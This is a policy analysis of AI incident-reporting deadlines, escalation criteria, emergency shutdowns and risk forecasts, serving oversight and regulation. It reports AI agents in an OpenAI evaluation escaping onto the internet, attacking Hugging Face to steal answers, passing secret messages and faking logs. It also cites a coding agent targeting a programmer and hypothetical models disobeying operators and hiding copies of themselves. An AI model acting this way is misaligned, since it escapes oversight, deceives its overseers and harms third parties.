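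New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition as California and the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal finding. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the date.

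New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's for the same events, so the severity or danger of the events can't explain the difference. The two legislatures seem to have disagreed about how long a developer needs before it can file a useful report.

Both states list four items for the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither list includes whether the danger is continuing or how long there is to stop it. An official sorting several reports would have to rely on developers mentioning this in their descriptions. New York does separate severity from urgency later, when its new AI office decides whether to pass a report to other agencies. The office's considerations include the severity of the incident and, as a separate item, "potential ongoing risks".

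### The European deadlines

Under the current text of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help to run power networks or choose job applicants, must report "serious incidents" (European Commission, *Article 73*). These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that providers don't have to report lesser incidents.

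A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is usually due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for the infrastructure category and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of people's legal protections across several member states.

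The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. It sets similar deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Rule | Severity test | Urgency test | Deadline |
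|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary | Critical safety incident | None | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53, short | Critical safety incident | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, ordinary | Critical safety incident | None | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| RAISE Act, short | Critical safety incident | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
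| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | None | 2 days from awareness |
| Article 73 | Death | None | 10 days from awareness |
| Article 73 | Other serious incident | None | 15 days from awareness |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None | 2 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
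| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | None | 5 days, as above |
| Code of Practice | Death | None | 10 days, as above |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | None | 15 days, as above |

In its summary of Article 73, the Commission describes the time limits as depending on severity, which is hard to reconcile with the actual deadlines. A provider has two days to report that an AI system wrecked part of a power network, even if nobody died, but ten days to report that a system killed three patients.

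The number of people affected could explain part of this, since a blackout may affect a million. So could the danger still to come, because people may go on suffering while the power is off. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as discussed by the law firm Freshfields, an imminent threat to life can make a disruption "serious". But the disruption also has to be irreversible, which is a poor proxy for urgency. Suppose one blackout has burnt out transformers that will take months to replace, while engineers could end another tonight with help from a neighbouring network. Only the first clearly gets the two-day deadline, although an early report could do more good in the second.

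The most likely reason for the longer limit for deaths is that the cause can take longer to establish. A hospital patient whose treatment involved an AI system may have died of the original illness, and doctors may need days to find out. After a power failure, engineers may be able to find the cause in a control system's logs within hours. A provider who suspects a link between the system and the death on the first day still has to report it immediately, so the ten days matter mainly when the cause is unclear.

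The Code counts reporting deadlines from when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, since the developer may not hear promptly from the people who use the model. If a system fails on March 1 and the developer first learns on March 20 that its model was involved, a two-day deadline ends on March 22. This is fair to the developer, but the authorities may not receive the report until three weeks after the harm.

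The Code's five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights. In the hypothetical theft described earlier, criminals needed 120 days to turn a stolen model against hospitals. A developer who noticed the theft as it finished would have to report it within five days. If the authorities then warned the hospitals immediately, the hospitals would have at least 115 days to do 90 days of work. Under SB 53, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody had been hurt.

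### A quick notice first

Two older European laws handle the problem by requiring several reports. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in essential sectors such as energy and health, requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Where relevant, the company must also state in the warning whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. A fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact, is due within 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the incident. The final report, which covers the probable cause, is due a month after that notification.

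DORA, the equivalent law for banks and other financial firms, sets even shorter deadlines. A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

These stages allow a warning to go out before the full explanation is ready. Other people may need the warning immediately, while investigators may need weeks to work out the cause. With a single deadline, legislators have to either accept a late warning or require an explanation before it can be reliable.

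The Code of Practice also requires reporting in stages. A developer's first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and any action the developer recommends to the authorities, but not the root cause. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. California and New York let developers amend their reports but don't require a second one.

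A 24-hour deadline for the first notice applies equally to an attack that ended yesterday and one that is still spreading, so it doesn't test for urgency. It works because it is short enough for many urgent cases, but officials also get hurried notices about events that are over, which is a form of over-triage.

The AI rules can overlap with older laws. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance would limit Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights where a sector already has equivalent reporting duties, such as those under NIS2. Other incidents would be reported under the sector's own rules.

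### One incident under every rule

A hypothetical incident in late 2028, when all these rules should be in force, shows how the reporting deadlines differ. A power company in a European city runs its network with an AI system. A software company that isn't subject to NIS2 built the system on a frontier model from an American developer that has signed the Code.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model stops obeying the operators and destroys transformers that will take months to replace. The power company and the software company know at once. A bank's payment service fails. |
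| 3 | A woman dies because her breathing machine has no power. |
| 5 | The bank classifies its failure as major. |
| 10 | The software company tells the developer that its model was running the network. |
| 20 | The developer's engineers read the logs and conclude that the loss of control caused the death. |
| 26 | The engineers find the same fault in a network in California. It will fail at hour 44 and put patients there in the same danger. The Californian operators need two hours to disconnect the model. |

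The next table gives the latest time for each report if a day counts as 24 hours and the bank sends its first notice right at the deadline.

| Report | Clock starts at hour | Due by hour |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notice from the bank | 5 | 9 |
| NIS2, early warning from the power company | 0 | 24 |
| Article 73, report from the software company | 0 | 48 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, warning of imminent danger | 26 | 50 |
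| Code of Practice, first report from the developer | 10 | 58 |
| NIS2, fuller notification | 0 | 72 |
| DORA, intermediate report | 9 | 81 |
| RAISE Act, ordinary report | 20 | 92 |
| SB 53, ordinary report | 20 | 380 |

The Californian operators have to start disconnecting the model by hour 42. Only the bank and the power company must report before then, but they report to European authorities and may know nothing about California. The developer's 24-hour deadline falls at hour 50, six hours after the second blackout. A responsible developer would telephone the Californian operators at hour 26, but the reporting rules don't require the developer to act that soon.

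Small changes to the facts can greatly change the deadlines without changing the danger in California. If the woman's machine had a battery and nobody was hurt, there would probably be no critical safety incident, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had deceived its developer. Without such an incident, both American deadlines, including the one for imminent danger, would no longer apply, even though the engineers would still discover the fault 18 hours before the second blackout.

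If engineers could instead repair the transformers the same afternoon, the disruption might not be irreversible, and the European deadlines would then be based on the death. The software company would have until about hour 243 to report under Article 73 if it learned of the death when it happened, and the developer would have until hour 250 under the Code. These limits are about eight days later than those for an irreversible disruption, but either company would still have to report sooner if it established the cause sooner.

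### How OpenAI sorts incidents internally

The right people inside a company have to hear about an incident before the company can meet a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for this purpose. Its public description says incidents may be detected through channels including automated monitoring, employees, user complaints and the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Other teams investigate, contain the damage and look for the root cause.

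OpenAI's published outline of its plan mentions severity but not urgency. The full plan may well include response times, and OpenAI has reasons not to publish every detail of how it handles an attack. Still, staff who follow the outline could give a modest incident a low rating and leave it in a queue through the last few hours in which they could stop it.

OpenAI also assesses whether it has to report the incident to an authority. If it does, the company gathers information "from the investigation and remediation phase" and reports within the legal deadline. Reporting after the investigation suits a 15-day deadline, but with a 24-hour deadline a company has to consider its duty to report at the start, because the investigation may take longer than a day.

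### The first year of SB 53

Of the two American laws, only SB 53 is in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so its deadlines will probably have little practical effect before then. The Code of Practice remains in place.

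The main test of SB 53 was an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

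At a hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury, so the first and third categories didn't apply, and there was no sign of catastrophic harm. The deception category is a closer call. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, and the hacking test the agents were taking isn't obviously such an evaluation. But the incident would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so the same incident looks reportable within five days in Europe but not reportable in California.

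A shorter reporting deadline in California would have made no difference, because the reporting period never began. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom the company had given access. Those investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But after the attack, the company asked the state to amend the law and "expand safeguards", according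 to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

It is hard to judge how well the law works for incidents that do qualify. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. In February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first official summary of the reports Cal OES has reviewed, which will be anonymised, is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Singer and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious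 incidents.

### How short should a deadline be?

California's legislators wrote in the law that authorities need to hear promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". This reason for prompt reporting concerns danger still to come, so it fits the 24-hour rule much better than the 15-day one. New York's legislators used almost the same words to introduce a 72-hour deadline.

A short deadline can also help preserve evidence, because a company has to secure its logs soon after an incident to report on time. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm act legal, describes the Commission's concern that information about the lead-up to an incident is scattered and easily overwritten. The Commission wants providers to record this information continuously, before anything goes wrong.

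Companies have reasons to want more time to report. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the 72-hour rule was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, and elsewhere calls the same limit in SB 1047 "aggressive". In the first three days, engineers may still be trying to stop the incident, and their first explanation may be wrong. A mistaken report could also cause legal trouble. The Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice. A large developer that fails to report under SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so its lawyers have a reason to check both whether it must report and what the report contains.

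These objections are strong against requiring a full explanation within three days, but much weaker against requiring a short first notice. An engineer doesn't need to know the root cause to report that a model is out of control, that it is still running in two other places, and that the operators there have until the evening to disconnect it. Legislators could require such a notice within hours and the explanation later, as NIS2 and DORA do. They would have to accept more false alarms, and officials would need enough staff to read the notices.

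None of the reporting deadlines includes the time officials need to respond. Under Article 73, a national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, so even when a report is due within two days, the authority's response may come nine days after the provider learned of the incident. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but sets no deadline for the review.

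## Escalation before harm is confirmed, and harms that build up slowly

Most legal duties to report an AI incident begin only after someone has been harmed. Preventing the harm requires an earlier trigger, and some harms build up so gradually that no single event triggers a report. Gomez and colleagues examined both problems by applying their own eight criteria for escalation to ten incidents.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

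To decide whether an incident needs an international response, an assessor works through these questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's systems without permission, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation, even if nobody has suffered harm yet.
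4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one case.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Do countries have to work together to contain it?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The outcome is "escalate" if an incident meets the third criterion, or if it is severe and spreads across borders. The outcome is "alert" for a near miss, or for a milder incident that matters to other countries. For all other incidents, the outcome is "discard".

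For each incident, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

Five incidents ended in "escalate". In one, attackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure. This triggered immediate escalation, although it doesn't obviously fit any of the three conditions in question 3. Two Russian influence operations were escalated because they formed a pattern, crossed borders and did lasting damage. In one, more than 280 websites carried propaganda intended for AI developers to collect as training data, and an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the propaganda's claims 33% of the time.

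The other two escalations depended on adding up many small harms. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but the researchers rated millions of them together at 4 or 5. The other case was psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths.

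Two incidents resulted in an "alert". In the first, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. Little harm had followed, but criminals with the same access could have done a great deal. In the second, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code.

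Three incidents ended in "discard". One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another involved military targeting systems, which fell under an exclusion. The third was a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker beforehand, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. AI hadn't caused the shooting, so the case failed the first question. This result is correct because the criteria concern international responses, but the flagged conversations may have been the last chance to prevent the deaths. A local version of the rule would need to cover dangers that an AI company is the first to notice, even if AI doesn't cause them.

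The exercise shows how the criteria work better than it shows how reliable they are, because the researchers both wrote the criteria and chose the incidents. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Severity was especially hard to rate. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, because the scales describe distress and lost dignity poorly. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining those ratings. The researchers still counted both as severe when they considered all the harm together.

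### How existing laws miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in existing rules that lead authorities to miss incidents. The most basic is the requirement for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. The only trigger they found in SB 53 and the AI Act that works without confirmed harm is California's category for models that deceive their developers.

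The laws also assess incidents one at a time, so thousands of small harms with the same cause may never reach a threshold. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

Some legal thresholds are impractical to test. To recognise a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act, a developer would have to list all the relevant legal duties, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are precise, but a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both. DORA again takes a middle course, with several measurable limits, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

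The fourth pattern is the use of rules designed for single events on harms that never stop, which Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions.

New triggers alone wouldn't fix these gaps. If people haven't agreed on what counts as psychological harm, nobody can rate its severity, and a threshold for it has no effect. Even an agreed definition is of little use if no one has the data to apply it.

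### When to act before the harm is visible

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- The intervention window is narrow.
- Without action, severe and irreversible harm is very likely.
- Nobody can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself.

The last condition is a strong reason for sharing information. A developer might see a conversation about growing a virus, while the police see the same person buying laboratory equipment. Neither may have enough evidence to act alone. The researchers say developers usually see the danger first but have the least incentive to report it. They see this as an argument for mandatory reporting.

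Low slack and a large expected loss would be better tests than the first two conditions, a narrow window and a high probability. A window may leave plenty of slack even if it is narrow, or none even if it is long. Requiring a high probability would exclude a 5% chance of a pandemic, which most governments would want to hear about.

The clearest precedent for acting early is the World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza. If cases double every five days, a country that waits for 64 cases will report 30 days later than one that reports the first.

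The list works because doctors already know what smallpox does and how it spreads, so a confirmed case is enough to justify a report. Criterion 3 applies the same idea to AI. Stolen model weights fit it well because a developer can often establish that someone has copied them. Help with a biological weapon is harder to define because an explanation that helps an attacker may also appear in a textbook. Someone has to decide how much help counts before developers can report it consistently.

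### What happened to speed

Gomez and colleagues chose their criteria from 27 candidate dimensions. They kept nine, counting the kind of harm and its severity as two, merged another nine into those, and excluded the remaining nine.

One of the merged dimensions was "propagation velocity", or how fast an incident spreads. The researchers describe it as "relevant to urgency but not independently escalation-determining" and include it in the question about spread across borders. That is reasonable for deciding whether countries need to coordinate, but an "escalate" result still has no deadline, and an incident that spreads quickly inside one country gets no extra weight for its speed.

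The researchers excluded detection time because it is a property of the monitoring system, not the incident. But slow detection uses up the intervention window. In the weight-theft case, a developer who notices on day five of the six-day window has one day left for a response that takes two. None of the 27 dimensions measures how long a response takes.

### Harms with no starting event

A standing condition is a continuing harm that affects many people and has no single starting event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, but the proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

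Among hundreds of millions of users, many will be ill for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so these figures don't show that chatbots harmed all those people. But if chatbots made even a small fraction of them worse, the total harm could be large.

A trigger designed for single events can't handle harms that build up slowly. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 70,000 of them show signs of a mental health crisis in a normal week. If any such sign requires a report, the trigger fires every week and officials soon learn nothing from it. A trigger that requires 50 deaths in a single incident, on the other hand, may never fire.

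Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in a harm's rate, severity or distribution. Financial firms already monitor fraud this way, by comparing losses with a baseline and escalating when they exceed a tolerance. In the chatbot example, the normal rate is 0.07%, and the developer might set a tolerance of 0.08%. If an update makes the chatbot more flattering and the rate rises to 0.09%, the developer would escalate. The increase means 20,000 more cases a week, even if no single conversation looks unusual. A sudden rise after an update is also better evidence that the chatbot is responsible than the original 70,000 cases.

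Under the proposal, developers first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and the "disempowerment potential" in the Claude study overlap but don't measure the same thing. They then monitor those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, they set the tolerances. Banking regulators followed a similar order, since they could monitor operational losses only after banks had agreed on how to classify them.

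The developer also needs enough data. In a random sample of 10,000 users, it should expect seven cases at the old rate and nine at the new one. At the old rate, chance alone would produce nine or more cases about a quarter of the time, so the developer couldn't tell whether the rate had changed. In a sample of a million, the expected number would rise from 700 to 900, an increase that chance alone would almost never produce.

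Watching for change has two weaknesses. If the normal rate is already unacceptable, a trigger based on change will never fire. If the developer recalculates "normal" every month, a slow increase can go unnoticed for years. A fixed ceiling solves both problems. British financial firms have to set a similar limit, called an "impact tolerance", at the point where disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues also include fixed thresholds among the possible triggers.

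The overall rate could also stay the same while the harm shifts towards teenagers or people with psychosis, which is one reason to monitor how the harm is distributed. The researchers want severity scales to account for how vulnerable the victims are.

Standing conditions rarely have a final deadline. Their urgency comes from the cases that each week adds, so officials can compare them with other dangers by how much harm a delay would add. In the example, a fix that takes two weeks to deploy will come too late to prevent about 40,000 extra cases, and postponing it by a week adds another 20,000.

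### Planning for loss of control

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, could take years or minutes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted those 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has started. For example, engineers might stop a model in minutes but need months to remove its malware from hospital computers.

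From this they derive three degrees of loss of control:

- "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure based on an American threshold for national emergencies.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

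Persistence is worth recording because it is related to lead time, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. A one-day banking failure and a two-year computer infection would therefore land on the same point if they cost the same. Stix and colleagues argue that harms that take longer to interrupt usually cost more, but acknowledge that the two measures aren't always equivalent. Neither axis shows how long people have to act. The study also leaves out the gradual loss of human influence to AI, which would be ongoing and very large in scale.

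Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives speed a larger role and recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. In an accident, AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. The circuit-breakers disconnect the AI systems quickly, and people can reset the breakers once it is safe. If a circuit-breaker fails, the systems should stay disconnected.

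Gruetzemacher recommends stepwise escalation against an adversary, meaning an AI system that deliberately resists human control. Each stronger measure needs authorisation from someone more senior. Every measure stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because the system might have hidden copies of itself and could start again when the restrictions end.

The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or computing more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

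The split between accidents and adversaries reflects an incident's cause better than its speed. Gruetzemacher counts "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over many years, as an accident, but it has no obvious moment at which a circuit-breaker would trip. An adversarial system may be most vulnerable just after it escapes, before it has made backup copies, and responders could miss that opportunity if senior officials take a day to authorise a response. Gruetzemacher does allow automatic measures against adversaries in extreme circumstances, and notes that responders need a way to tell the two kinds of incident apart.

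Responders can decide whether to automate by comparing the time left to prevent harm with the time people need to act. Suppose a model will finish copying itself to outside computers in ten minutes. If staff need 15 minutes to assess the alert and one minute to stop the model, they will be six minutes too late. If the alert stops the model automatically, it will do so with nine minutes to spare. The timing is the same whether the model is malicious or malfunctioning.

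### Emergency shutdowns

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop a research model's output in well under a minute once someone decides to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

The decision can take much longer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, but if they used the full half hour, they would stop the self-copying model about 20 minutes too late.

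Axios also reports that OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdowns for "severe issues". Severity alone is a poor test for whether a shutdown should be autonomous, since staff may have weeks to act on a severe problem.

California may give state officials a shutdown power too. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom revived the "kill switch" idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. Under the resulting recommendations, released on November 18, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

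These proposals are not yet law. Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported a push for quick action on November 26. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

Hashim and colleagues say the shutdown power is for "imminent catastrophe", and a proposed ballot measure in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* provides for emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm". If "imminent" means that the harm is near, officials could act too late. In the weight-theft case, an order to the developer would be useless once the thieves had their copy, months before the attack on the hospitals. The International Court of Justice has a better test, which is whether irreparable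 damage could occur before its ordinary process ends. California could likewise allow an emergency order when the usual procedure would take longer than the time left to prevent the harm.

The state also has to learn of the danger in time to act. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, but the power to order a shutdown is of little use in a ten-minute emergency if the report can take 24 hours.

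### False alarms and costly halts

A trigger that fires before any harm will sometimes fire when no harm was coming, and a halt can be disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These were deliberate precautions, but an equally long halt after a false alarm would be just as disruptive.

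False alarms can outnumber real ones because dangerous events are rare. Suppose ten out of a million model runs are dangerous. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts will be real. Staff may start to ignore alerts, although evidence from weather warnings is mixed on how strong this effect is. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of loss of control will lead people to "cry wolf" and make others sceptical of the danger.

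Even so, an alert that is probably false can justify a cheap halt. If a halt would reliably prevent the loss, it is worth its cost when the probability of a real danger is above this level:

break-even probability = cost of the halt ÷ loss prevented

The next table uses invented costs and assumes that the halt would prevent a $1 billion loss.

| Halt | Cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
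| Pause one run for half an hour | $10,000 | 0.001% |
| Stop all of a company's training for two weeks | $100 million | 10% |
| Disconnect a region's data centres | $2 billion | None, because the halt costs more than the loss |

If 1% of alerts are real, staff should pause the run after each alert but shouldn't stop all training without more evidence. The short pause can also give them time to gather it.

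Gruetzemacher similarly concludes that the threshold for each class of measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. But Gruetzemacher describes this threshold as a level of damage to society. Officials need to include expected damage in that level, because counting only past damage would mean waiting for confirmed harm. Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power for a shutdown, which would make the shutdown less harmful and so lower the probability needed to justify it.

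The objection is much weaker against reports than against halts. The WHO's list requires a country to report a case of smallpox but doesn't require it to close its borders. If a developer reports a suspected theft of weights and turns out to be wrong, officials may lose a few hours. If every report could bring an immediate shutdown, developers would have a reason to look less closely for problems. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring early reports on modest evidence and demanding stronger evidence for halts, which are more damaging.

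## Probability by a date in AI risk forecasts

Officials can't judge whether a halt would do more good than harm without knowing how likely the danger is. If the danger has never occurred, they usually have to take that probability from a forecast, which they can use only if they know which danger it covers and over what period.

### What a usable forecast states

A usable forecast specifies an outcome of known severity, a probability and a period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts made by four leading AI models. In September 2026, their median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2030.

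The probability in even a careful forecast can depend on an unstated choice about how to measure severity. For smaller harms, the dashboard equates $220 billion of damage with 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm imply about $20 million and $100 million per death. Forecasters who agreed about the future could therefore give different probabilities of a "severe" incident only because they convert money into lives at different rates.

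A "p(doom)", or probability of doom, is often given without a time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher in public debate. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a well-known survey figure: the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. That figure doesn't include a date for human-level AI or the time between its arrival and the disaster. The period matters because a 20% chance of extinction by 2030 would call for immediate emergency measures, while the same chance over the next 500 years would leave time to study the problem.

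An arrival date alone, such as "human-level AI by 2050", gives no harm and no probability, and a reader can't tell whether the forecaster thinks 2030 is possible. A warning can also give a grave harm and a date but no probability. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", where "could" might mean 1% or 60%.

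### Cumulative probability and yearly hazard

Cumulative probability is the chance that an event will have happened by a given date. Yearly hazard is the chance that it will happen in a particular year if it hasn't happened already. Forecasters usually publish cumulative probabilities, but planners often need yearly hazards to see when the danger is greatest.

If the hazard is the same every year, a planner can calculate it from the cumulative probability:

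yearly hazard = 1 − (1 − cumulative probability)^(1 ÷ number of years)

If the annual risk is constant, a 10% chance within ten years works out to 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05% a year. But the entire 10% could fall in year three, for example if the only danger came from one model due for release that year.

| By the end of | Risk spread evenly | Risk all in year three |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2.1% | 0% |
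| Year 3 | 3.1% | 10% |
| Year 5 | 5.1% | 10% |
| Year 10 | 10% | 10% |

Suppose an AI danger has a 10% chance of occurring within ten years, and a safeguard that would remove it takes two years to build. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, starting work a year late adds about one percentage point of risk. If all the risk falls in year three, a safeguard started today would be ready just in time, but one started a year late would be useless. Someone who knows only the ten-year probability can't tell which case applies.

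The institute's dashboard gives forecasts for several dates, so a reader can work out roughly how the hazard changes.

| Period | Cumulative probability at the end | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| September 2027 to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | about 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | about 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | about 0.14% |

Someone who saw only the figure for 2100 and spread it evenly over the years before it would get about 0.18% a year, which is 18 times the forecast for the first year and well below the average for 2031 to 2050.

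These hazards are approximate because each published figure is the median of four models' forecasts, which for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave lower figures: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute notes that an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, but success on questions with known answers is weaker evidence that a model can accurately forecast a catastrophe that has never happened.

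Each model's forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI ability in March 2027 would be at the high end of the range it had forecast. A planner who thinks AI is advancing faster than forecasters assumed should therefore raise their estimate of the near-term hazard.

### Reading a forecast with a lead time in mind

A planner whose response takes five years first needs to know the probability that the danger arrives within five years, because that is the probability that the response will be too late even if work starts today. This probability can be substantial even when the median date, by which the forecaster gives the danger a 50% chance of arriving, is decades away.

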